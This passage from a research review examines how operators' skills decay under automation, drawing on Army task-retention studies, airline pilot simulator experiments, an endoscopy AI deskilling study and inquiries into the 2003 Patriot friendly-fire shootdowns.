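Savick (2002), in *Personnel and Training Evaluation for the M270A1 Fire Control System*, used a computer simulation to estimate how aptitude and practice together affect performance. The M270A1 is a rocket launcher whose operators work from a console, and the Army worried that many of them would not use their training for months or even years after the course. Instructors estimated how long each action took and how often a soldier would get it right the first time. Savick varied how often soldiers trained and the minimum aptitude score for entering the course, which was 105.

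At an entry score of 105, training less than twice a year instead of once a month lowered the chance of success on each action by 2 to 10 percent. Lowering the entry score to 90 as well increased the loss to between 8 and 21 percent. With rare training but an entry score of 115, the results ranged from a 2 percent gain to a 5 percent loss. In this simulation, recruiting more able soldiers made up for most of the lost practice. But these figures come from a model built on instructors' estimates, and Savick did not measure any soldier's performance after a gap in training.

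### Recalled reservists

Military researchers can rarely follow people through a year without practice, because the services don't deliberately leave soldiers idle. The 1991 Gulf War provided a natural experiment when the Army recalled soldiers from the Individual Ready Reserve, which is made up of people who have left active service but can be called back. The Army then asked its research institute to find out how much skill they had lost.

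*Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Call-Up* (Steinberg, 1991) describes the 3,051 soldiers who answered the institute's questionnaire at seven Army posts. Of these, 78 percent had been in the reserve for 3 to 12 months and 14 percent for longer. Infantry, supply, combat engineering, mechanical maintenance and armor made up 82 percent of the group, so air defenders were at most a small part of it. Soldiers who left for medical or hardship reasons did not fill in the questionnaire, which may have removed some of the least ready from the sample.

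Soldiers who felt positive about being called up were more likely to say they were technically prepared for their jobs. Soldiers' attitudes did not differ by how long they had been in the reserve. People may feel better about a recall because they remember their jobs, but cheerful people may also rate themselves generously. The same bias could affect *Skill Deterioration and Retraining Needs of Navy Individual Ready Reservists*, a study by Hall and Willis that estimated skill loss in 16 critical Navy jobs from questionnaires mailed to reservists and active sailors. Such answers can show where people feel rusty, but not whether they could still do the work.

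Steinberg reports that the institute also used individual performance tests. These are better evidence of skill decay than questionnaires, but infantrymen were the largest group in the survey, at 27 percent, and their scores would be a weak guide to air defense. Soldiers practice basic infantry skills many times during their service, whereas an air-defense operator may have stopped an engagement only in a few training scenarios.

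### Skilled people who go years without full practice

The longest gaps in this research involve military pilots. In a 1967 study that Gawron reviews, Caines and Danoff compared pilots in flying jobs with pilots who flew only enough to stay proficient. Their sample of 176 included fighter, attack and transport pilots. The proficiency flyers had more deficiencies, from takeoff to landing, and those who had flown that way for two years or more had significantly more than the rest. The worst problems came in tasks that required pilots to process a lot of information quickly while controlling the aircraft.

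These pilots still used their skills, but no longer at full difficulty. Patriot operators on a quiet deployment are in a similar position, because they seldom have to sort out a contradictory track under time pressure. The pilots were weakest at the skill most like an override.

Wilson (1973) found less decline in naval aviators. Fifteen of them, some current and others away for one or two years, made simulated carrier landings. Those away for a year did slightly worse than the current pilots, and those away for two years did no worse than those away for one. Pilots with more than 1,100 flight hours also tended to do better. With about five pilots in each group, the study could easily have missed a real loss of skill. Landing is also a practiced, continuous maneuver, the kind of skill that lasts best in the other studies.

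The Navy has a related problem when sailors finish a course and then wait to use what they learned. CNA's *Measuring Learning Transfer* describes an effort to measure which skills from initial training decay during that wait. An Aegis sailor who reports to a ship in maintenance might have such a wait, and by the first real watch, nobody could easily tell whether the sailor had forgotten a skill or had never learned it well.

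None of these studies tested whether Patriot or Aegis operators could still recognize a misclassified track and stop the shot after months without practice. The Army's forecasting method gives an indirect estimate of how well they would retain part of that skill.

### Forecasting loss from a task's features

The long-term aim of the Chaparral research was to predict how fast soldiers lose proficiency at any skill. Six years later, *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) described a method that unit trainers could use without testing anyone. A trainer who knows the task answers up to ten questions about it and adds up the points. A higher total means soldiers should remember the task for longer. The computer version, for the Apple II, was called the User's Decision Aid.

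| Question about the task | Answers and points |
|---|---|
| 1. Do soldiers use a job or memory aid? | Yes 1, no 0 |
| 2. How good is the aid? | Excellent 56, very good 25, marginally good 2, poor 1 |
| 3. How many steps? | One 25, two to five 14, six to ten 12, more than ten 0 |
| 4. Must the steps follow a set order? | None 10, all 5, some 0 |
| 5. Can soldiers tell from the task itself that they are doing it right? | All steps 22, most 19, a few 11, none 0 |
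| 6. Is there a time limit? | None 40, easy to meet 35, difficult 0 |
| 7. How much thinking does it take? | Almost none 37, simple 28, complex 3, very complex 0 |
| 8. How many facts must soldiers memorize? | None 20, one to three 18, four to eight 13, more than eight 0 |
| 9. How hard are the facts to remember? | None to remember 34, not hard 31, somewhat hard 12, very hard 0 |
| 10. How much fine motor skill does it take? | None 2, small 0, considerable 16, very great 3 |

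Raters skip the question about an aid's quality if soldiers have no aid. They skip questions 3 to 5 if the aid is excellent, because it leads the soldier through every step, and questions 4 and 5 if the task has only one step.

The rater then looks up the total in a table, which gives the percentage of soldiers in a unit who should still be able to do the task correctly. The table has estimates for each week up to 26 weeks and each month up to a year, counting from the last time the soldiers did the task correctly. In the manual's example, a task scores 140, and 36 percent of soldiers should still be able to do it correctly after 16 weeks.

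The points largely agree with the field studies. An excellent aid is worth more than any other single answer, followed by the lack of a time limit. The Chaparral crewmen had a detailed manual and generous time, so the method would also have predicted good retention for them. The scoring can produce odd results, though, such as a lower score for a better aid. With a very good aid, which earns 25 points, a short task with no set order and a clear internal logic earns another 46 on questions 3 to 5, for a total of 71. With an excellent aid, the same task earns 56 points and skips those questions.

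Rose and colleagues say they derived the method from field tests of Army troops and validated it against such data, but the manual gives no figures for how closely the predictions matched the results. The project's staff scored all the tasks common to every soldier, along with those of infantrymen, cannon crews and one type of tank crew, but not those of any air-defense specialty. Savick later applied the method to the rocket launcher's console, which suggests Army researchers considered it suitable for console work.

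### Two Patriot tasks

The table below applies the method to two Patriot tasks. The first is emplacement, in which a crew sets up its equipment at a new site by following a long checklist. The second is only the last part of an override, the console steps that stop an engagement after the crew has noticed the track and decided that the computer is wrong. The ratings are illustrative assumptions, and an experienced Patriot trainer might choose different ones.

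| Question | Emplacement with a checklist | Console steps to stop an engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aid | Yes: 1 | No: 0 |
| 2. Quality of aid | Very good: 25 | Skipped |
| 3. Steps | More than ten: 0 | Two to five: 14 |
| 4. Set order | Some steps: 0 | All steps: 5 |
| 5. Built-in logic | Most steps: 19 | A few steps: 11 |
| 6. Time limit | Easy to meet: 35 | Difficult: 0 |
| 7. Thinking | Simple: 28 | Simple: 28 |
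| 8. Facts | One to three: 18 | One to three: 18 |
| 9. Difficulty of facts | Not hard: 31 | Somewhat hard: 12 |
| 10. Motor skill | Small: 0 | Small: 0 |
| **Total** | **157** | **88** |

Emplacement scores above the manual's example of 140, so the method predicts that more than 36 percent of soldiers could still do it after 16 weeks. Stopping an engagement scores well below 140, so the predicted share is under 36 percent. Emplacement is the longer task, but soldiers should retain it better because the checklist greatly reduces what they must remember and they have time to use it.

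These totals are sensitive to a single answer. If the rater judges the emplacement checklist to be only marginally good, the total drops from 157 to 134, which is below the example. A printed label on the console that was very good by the manual's standards would raise the score for stopping an engagement by 26 points, to 114, but the operator would still need time to read it.

The question about the time limit carries even more points, and its answer depends on how the unit runs its tests. Rose and colleagues tell raters to judge a task as a unit would test it, "not as they would be performed in an operational situation". If an evaluator warns the operator that a hold-fire order is coming and allows plenty of time, the time limit becomes easy to meet and the total rises from 88 to 123. The method would then predict more successes on the test, even though the operator would be no better prepared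 for a real misclassification.

### Judgment and other omissions

Judgment is the hardest part of an override to score. Rose and colleagues define a step as an activity that an observer can see begin and end. They count identifying a tank as one step, even though the soldier makes several decisions to do it. Under that rule, deciding whether a track is really a missile is also a one-step task.

A rater might give that decision 25 points for having one step, 13 for requiring four to eight facts, 12 for facts that are somewhat hard, 2 for needing no motor skill, and none for its difficult time limit or very complex thinking. The total would be 52, so the method would predict that operators lose this ability faster than the console steps. That agrees with the laboratory finding that people lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

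The low score is plausible, but the method gives the same zero for very complex thinking whether the evidence clearly points to an aircraft or the radar, flight schedule and battalion give conflicting information. It predicts what percentage of soldiers will perform the task correctly, which assumes that an evaluator can say what correct performance is. With an ambiguous track, a pass-or-fail score based on the outcome would fail an operator who held fire for good reasons and let a missile through, and pass one who fired carelessly and happened to be right.

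The questions also leave out how well the soldiers first learned the task, which Shields and colleagues considered the most important influence on retention. A battery that had barely passed its course would get the same forecast as one that had drilled the steps for weeks. The method doesn't account for aptitude either, and Rose and colleagues caution that it can't predict how an individual soldier will perform.

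It also rates one soldier's task at a time. The forecast for the console steps assumes that the operator knows which track to stop, but that may depend on an assistant speaking up or a battalion director answering the call. A battery could retain every individual skill in the table and still fail to stop the shot because nobody passed on the warning.

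## What happens to pilots and others who supervise automation

Most of the soldiers in these tests had stopped doing the task before researchers tested them. An air-defense crew, by contrast, watches a computer do the task every day and may learn something from watching. Airline pilots, chemical-plant operators and some doctors now work in much the same way, and researchers have tested several of these groups with the automation switched off.

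### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants, is the classic statement of the problem. Bainbridge argues that engineers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, yet leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the plant and cognitive skill to find the fault, but automation has removed the daily work that maintained both.

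Bainbridge's main evidence on manual skill comes from studies of process operators who had to move a plant's output from one level to another. Experienced operators used as few actions as possible, and the output moved smoothly to its new level. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. Bainbridge reasons that an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a novice again, because the ability to judge the size and timing of each adjustment is lost first. That operator must make a change and wait to see what happens. If the plant then behaves oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would on an ordinary shift.

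Operators' knowledge of the plant also declines. People most easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. She suspected that the supervisors of her day, many of them former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", and that the next generation would not have those skills.

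She separates skill decay from a shorter-lived problem. Manual operators would sometimes come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once hasn't had that time, so even a well-practiced operator will decide with little information.

The process-control evidence is a weak measure of skill decay. The studies compared experienced people with inexperienced ones, and Bainbridge gives no case in which anyone tested the same operators before and after a long period of monitoring. She also tells an anecdote about an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She uses it to show how much people value their skill, but the operators were also getting practice. A Patriot crew can't safely practice this way, since that would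 mean firing at passing aircraft.

If Bainbridge is right, supervisors who rarely do the work themselves should do it worse than those who do it often, and both their thinking and their handling of the controls should suffer. Aviation researchers have tested these predictions.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, including 623 in the previous year, so they were flying regularly. They had spent about three-quarters of their flying time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which handles most of the navigation. A second pilot, working with the researchers, followed orders but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

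The pilots first flew a route with varying amounts of automation. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. With the autopilot flying the arrival, the pilots missed 4 of 48 speed targets and 1 of 48 altitude targets. They then flew by hand without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, and missed 7 speed targets and 5 altitude targets, a difference that was not statistically significant. They struggled more when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced with all the aids off. Casner and colleagues judged the group's handling skills rusty but largely intact.

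The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer. All 16 had learned this method thoroughly, but none still practiced it. They could still use the equipment, with fifteen able to tune the beacon and fifteen able to fly to it, but all except one made errors in keeping track of the flight. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four read out an altitude from the chart but did not descend to it.

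Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| What the pilots did (of 16) | Altimeter lags | Heading indicator is wrong | All airspeed readings are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
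| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed the faults, but many had trouble dealing with them. The cockpit had a second, correct altimeter, and the five pilots who did not check it all drifted off their altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, half of the pilots set off the stall warning 4 to 13 times before they got the problem under control. Pilots who said their airline sometimes had them practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and does not prepare pilots for others.

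A misclassified track on a Patriot display is more like the instrument failures than like anything in the soldiers' tests, because neither sets off an alarm.

The experiment does not show how much of this was skill decay, because nobody had scored the same pilots earlier in their careers. Three of the 16 did not report considerable early training in puzzling readings, so they may never have learned to handle them well. The handling errors are also hard to compare with the thinking errors, because a 300-foot tolerance and an unset course are not on the same scale. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, used a stricter standard and got a different result. Airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell short of the standard for an airline transport license.

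US flying rules already allow for some of this difference. Casner and colleagues explain that a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight, if no passengers are aboard. The limit for flying on instruments, which demands more thinking, is six months.

### Recent practice against long experience

The 747 pilots all had similar jobs, so comparing them couldn't show what difference regular practice makes. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator after their regular license check. With one engine out and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, they flew an instrument approach toward a runway hidden by cloud, then abandoned the landing. Examiners judged that 22 percent flew noticeably worse than the rest, though still tolerably.

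The pilots' total flying hours, which ranged from 500 to 17,900, had no significant relationship with any measure of how well they flew. They had flown between zero and ten manual approaches in the previous month, with an average of three, and those who had flown more held their airspeed more steadily during the approach. The correlation between recent manual approaches and variation in speed was significant, at −0.44, and accounts for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in speed variation.

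Two things weaken the result. Ebbatson compared recent practice with 74 measures of performance and found a significant relationship with 12, when chance alone would produce about four. The airspeed result is the strongest of the 12. Pilots also have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, and Ebbatson notes that their attitude to risk may affect how often they do. Good hand-flyers might choose to fly by hand more often.

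An airline's schedule gives pilots less choice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 pilots picked at random by one European airline's roster department. Some flew short routes and landed often, while others flew long routes and seldom landed. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) analyzes the same flights further and gives each group's averages.

| Group | Pilots | Landings flown in past 30 days | Total flight hours | Years since flight school |
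|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 3,438 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 7,204 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 11,276 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 14,969 | 24.4 |

In a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, and pilots had to fly the rest of the approach to Munich on basic instruments. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Route type predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, and they conclude that recent practice matters significantly more than total hours or time since flight school. A long-haul captain with 15,000 hours can therefore still lose manual flying skill.

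Short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator and long-haul pilots flew an A340 simulator. Airbus designed the two types to handle alike, so the difference in aircraft is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the study's results don't rule that out. Some of the gap may also come from flying style. In the later analysis, long-haul pilots more often held a steady course slightly to one side of the correct one, without correcting it. Haslbeck and colleagues describe this as a way to save effort by accepting less accuracy.

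Casner and colleagues found pilots' manual skills largely intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann found them eroded. The two results are compatible because Casner's team counted only large errors, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured every deviation from the path. A pilot could lose a good deal of precision and still pass Casner's test.

In *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, Volz and Dorneich (2020) randomly assigned participants to plan flights by hand, with automation, or by alternating between the two. A difference in how well the groups later planned by hand could therefore be attributed to automation rather than to who chooses to practice. But flight planners have time to check their arithmetic, so even a large loss of skill would be an uncertain guide to decisions that an air-defense crew makes in seconds.

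### Doctors who worked without the software

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who still did some examinations unaided after their centers introduced automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centers installed software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after it arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

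The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients examined without it, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true loss could be slight or more than a third of the original rate. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, which suggests the doctors were mostly missing less dangerous growths.

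The patients differed slightly between the two periods. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and older patients are much more likely to have adenomas. The share of men rose, which should have increased detection. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 30 percent lower. But they adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest, so a 45-year-old counted the same as a 59-year-old.

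Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than the software might have influenced the findings. Workload is one possible factor, since the study includes 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, when 734 of them used the software. If the doctors really were that much busier, they may have looked less carefully because of their workload rather than the automation. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, which would have helped reveal such changes.

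Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept that detection fell but interpret the drop differently. They think doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to other work, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel, and that this is harmful only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the software is missing or wrong. Replying to this letter and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. Okumura and colleagues have since studied the question over a longer period, and an editorial on their work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents it as reassuring. The Polish result is therefore best treated as a warning that researchers have neither confirmed nor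 ruled out.

If the effect is real, a change of habit seems a more likely cause than lost skill, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the software in the second period. In the same exchange of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes traveled a shorter distance over the image when the software was running. Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the software to mark something instead of searching for themselves. An operator who has accepted thousands of correct track labels could pick up the same habit, and a few drills a year on the console steps would not necessarily break it.

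### What carries over to a console crew

A Patriot operator gets far less practice than anyone in these studies. The long-haul pilots had landed two to four times in the past month. Some of Ebbatson's pilots had made no manual approach that month, but they had made many earlier in their careers. An operator may never have manually engaged a real target. Simulated engagements count as practice, but months can pass between them. If pilots get worse as they go from sixteen landings a month to three, operators who go from a few engagements to none probably lose more skill, though the pilot studies don't show how much more.

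Air-defense operators also start with less skill than the pilots Casner studied. Those pilots had flown thousands of hours, roughly a quarter of them in aircraft without a flight management computer, and heavily practiced skills last longest. A Patriot operator has had only a course and some drills. Hawley's warning that operators may lose basic proficiency is therefore believable, but some may never have had it. Pilots who once flew well by hand are a good model for a veteran warrant officer, but not for a soldier on a first deployment.

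Flying a damaged 737 by hand through cloud is much harder than ordering an air-defense system to hold fire, so pilots' loss of precision is a poor guide to how well crews retain the console steps. The findings on navigation and instrument failures are more relevant, because navigating and handling instrument failures both require pilots to keep track of a situation and work out which source to believe, as air-defense crews must.

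Watching may also preserve some of a crew's knowledge. Operators monitor real air traffic through long shifts and learn which routes are busy and how bad weather affects their radar. Casner and colleagues had expected pilots to keep their navigation skills if they actively followed what the computer was doing. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. On average, they were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time when the autopilot was flying and 7 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76).

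Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots who habitually stop following the automation lose more skill. It might instead mean that distracted pilots perform badly on the day even though their skills are intact, and 16 pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right. Airlines already expect their crews to check the computer's work against charts and rough calculations, and most of these pilots still lost their place. Casner and colleagues doubt that people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails. Bainbridge more bluntly rejected the old remedy of making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

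Watching ordinary traffic every day should make a crew good at noticing a track that doesn't fit, but while the labels are right, it gives the crew almost no practice at checking another source and finding the cause. Many of the pilots went wrong at that step, though almost all had noticed their faulty instruments. Operators may also never learn whether a doubtful label was correct, since the track can leave the radar's range before anyone confirms what it was. According to Bainbridge, this kind of knowledge grows only through use and feedback.

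An air-defense crew also has less time to check the system. A pilot with a faulty altimeter had a working one across the cockpit and a few minutes to look at it, but a Patriot operator in automatic mode may have to reach battalion by radio before the system fires. Bainbridge thought a person could not check in real time that a computer was applying its rules correctly if the computer was there because it could weigh more information faster than a person. The operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

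For failures that develop a little more slowly, she suggested frequent practice on a realistic simulator to drill people in an immediate response that gives them time to think. Holding fire could be that response if the track is a friendly jet, but if it is a missile, the delay uses up the seconds the crew needs to stop it.

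## What inquiries and field observation show about Patriot crews

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two US Patriot units each shot down a friendly aircraft after the system reported a missile that did not exist. The other nine of the campaign's eleven US Patriot engagements were successful shots at ballistic missiles. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's program for fitting Patriot to its users, puts the friendly-fire rate at 18 percent of engagements. The figure alarmed the Army, but it comes from only two events and leaves out the friendly aircraft that crews tracked and correctly left alone.

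Much of the public account comes from Hawley, who quotes from Army board reports that were classified when he wrote. In 1992 he drafted a paper on the dangers of automated air defense, and he recalls a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team saying that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. His explanation is therefore worth taking seriously, but he was also investigating accidents he had expected for a decade.

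### The Tornado

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the first incident. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming toward them. The crew sent an electronic query to check whether the track was friendly and got no reply. They fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

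The British inquiry found several faults that had nothing to do with the crew's skill. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, based on types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended toward its airfield. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery to reach battalion. This gave them a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace and less chance of hearing that a friendly jet was due.

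According to the British summary, the crew had about a minute, but Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The two accounts may start counting from different points in the engagement. In a minute, a practiced crew could have questioned the label and called battalion, but in ten seconds it could have done little more than refuse to fire. The British inquiry thought that waiting would probably have worked, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

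The inquiry described the crew as fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on the particular threats in Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. It had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. An operator who has never practiced spotting false alarms never had that skill, so its absence is not skill decay.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot.

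On 2 April, less than two weeks after the first incident, Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director at battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which steers itself with its own seeker as it nears its target. With no ballistic missile in front of it, the seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

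An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the engagement after the launch. The board thought he had enough evidence to do so, but Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. To abort it, the director would have had to realize, while the missile was in the air, that the track was false and that his order had caused the shot.

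Hawley writes that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. If he did not know, the cause could have been poor training or a poor handover between shifts. If he forgot, he had lost situation awareness. The error would count as skill decay only if he had once understood how the modes worked. The standby procedure was too new for anyone to have forgotten it over months. His knowledge of automatic mode was probably older, but nobody has published a test score that would show whether it had weakened.

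After the second incident, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, took away crews' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and they launched no more missiles in that campaign. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place.

### What the inquiries said about training

The Army board criticized Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills" over high-level judgment. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) explain in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that units taught crews to fight an air battle much as they taught them to pack up their equipment and set it up at a new site. Setting up equipment follows a fixed sequence that an instructor can check step by step, but in an air battle the next action depends on what the crew has just seen, and more than one may be right. A trainee could pass each task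 and still have little idea how to fight the battle.

The board also said that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". That standard was Table VIII, the entry-level crew certification in the Army's gunnery tables, a numbered series of training and certification steps. Hawley and Mares (2007) report in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that their interviewees often compared Table VIII to a learner's permit. Crews certified at that level could handle situations in which everything was what it appeared to be.

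Operators also lacked information that the Army already had. According to Hawley, operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's computer could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and it was not added to operator training or unit procedures. Many operators therefore still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Because they had never been taught about the problem, their mistake was not a result of forgetting, and refresher training in the existing course would not have corrected it.

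The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions in 2004. It recommended that Patriot give operators more awareness of and control over each engagement, and that crews train on complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares add that training on copies of the 2003 incidents would not be enough, because the next surprise will be different. They think trainees recognize a scenario after about three uses and begin to play to it. A crew could then seem good at handling surprises when it had only memorized a few.

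All three inquiries criticized what crews had learned or what the system let them do. In the public accounts, none reported that crews had lost an earlier ability to handle a false track.

### The Army laboratory's investigation

In 2004, Major General Vane, the Fort Bliss commander who complained of boredom followed by panic, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the human side of the incidents. He wanted an explanation of how the air-defense branch had got into a position where the two shots were almost inevitable, not another reconstruction of them. Hawley led the work, which the laboratory called the Patriot Vigilance project. Over the summer and fall, the team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched crews train and operate.

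The team attributed automation bias among Patriot crews to a chain of causes that began long before the war. Designers automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to operators without working out whether people could do them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was confident in Patriot and encouraged crews to trust it. Hawley writes that the Army then reduced both crews' experience level and their training. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions in the battery control station and at battalion.

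The method suited Vane's question, but it could not detect skill decay. The team did not compare anyone's performance before and after a gap in practice, and it had no comparison group of crews who had practiced more recently. It could see that training was poor and that people trusted the machine, but interviews and observation after the fact could not show how much of a crew's weakness existed when it was certified and how much developed later.

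### Crews fresh from training

The laboratory got a better opportunity in 2005 and 2006, when the Army tested new Patriot software intended to fix many of the faults exposed in Iraq. The test also introduced a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser, which would give more people a fuller picture before a shot. Members of the laboratory's team watched the test unit prepare from fall 2005 through summer 2006.

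The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley blames inadequate standards, poor feedback to crews, and trainers who concentrated on getting through the events and paid too little attention to air battles, the unit's core task in the test. During the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". The test staff often rewrote events to work around what the crews could not do.

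Skill decay is an unlikely explanation for these failures because the crews had just finished months of preparation. Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more operator training than the Army's standard provided. If that standard left newly trained crews underprepared, the same was probably true of crews who had spent a year on a quiet deployment.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Hawley gives no scores, so it is unclear how far short the crews fell. The crews were also learning new software and a new command arrangement, and experienced operators may have had to unlearn old habits. Hawley points out that when a test unit is poorly trained, nobody can say whether the results reflect the people or the system. An expert crew might therefore also have had some of the friendly-fire incidents in the test.

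After a later Patriot test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing said the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

### Months to qualify, and how long people stay

Hawley's team compared Patriot preparation with two other jobs in which people watch tracks and make quick decisions. Hawley and Mares compared the figures with the certification program of one US Patriot battalion, the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery.

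| Job and qualification | Time allowed or required | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer, full certification | At least 31 months | Start of training |
| US en route air traffic controller, full certification | 28 to 40 months | Start of training |
| US Patriot battalion, Table VIII | Within 180 days | Arrival in the unit |
| US Patriot battalion, Table XII (the most advanced) | Within 270 days | Arrival in the unit |

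The Israeli minimum is more than three times the US battalion's limit for its highest certification. The real gap is smaller than that, because US soldiers attend an Army school before they arrive, while the Israeli and controller figures include experience on the job. The US figures are also deadlines from a single battalion, where training is supposed to continue after Table XII. The comparisons don't show that Israeli officers would have held fire on the Tornado, since the researchers did not test the groups against one another.

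Hawley and Mares support the comparison with a rule of thumb from the psychologist Donald Norman, who estimated that becoming an entry-level expert in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. Elsewhere they have used an estimate of 10,000 hours. The number depends on what counts as an expert, and the quality of practice matters as much as the total. Hawley and colleagues saw much unit training that resembled free play, in which crews worked through a scenario without an expert watching closely and explaining their mistakes. An operator could train this way for hundreds of hours and improve little.

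Even good training would not help for long if soldiers soon left the console. Armed Forces Journal describes Patriot units as very turbulent. Routine moves and support for two wars caused some of the turnover, but the Army's normal personnel system caused a considerable amount. Hawley argues that operators need several years to reach journeyman level, and that the system makes it difficult to keep them in one position that long. In 2017, Hawley wrote that this was still a problem.

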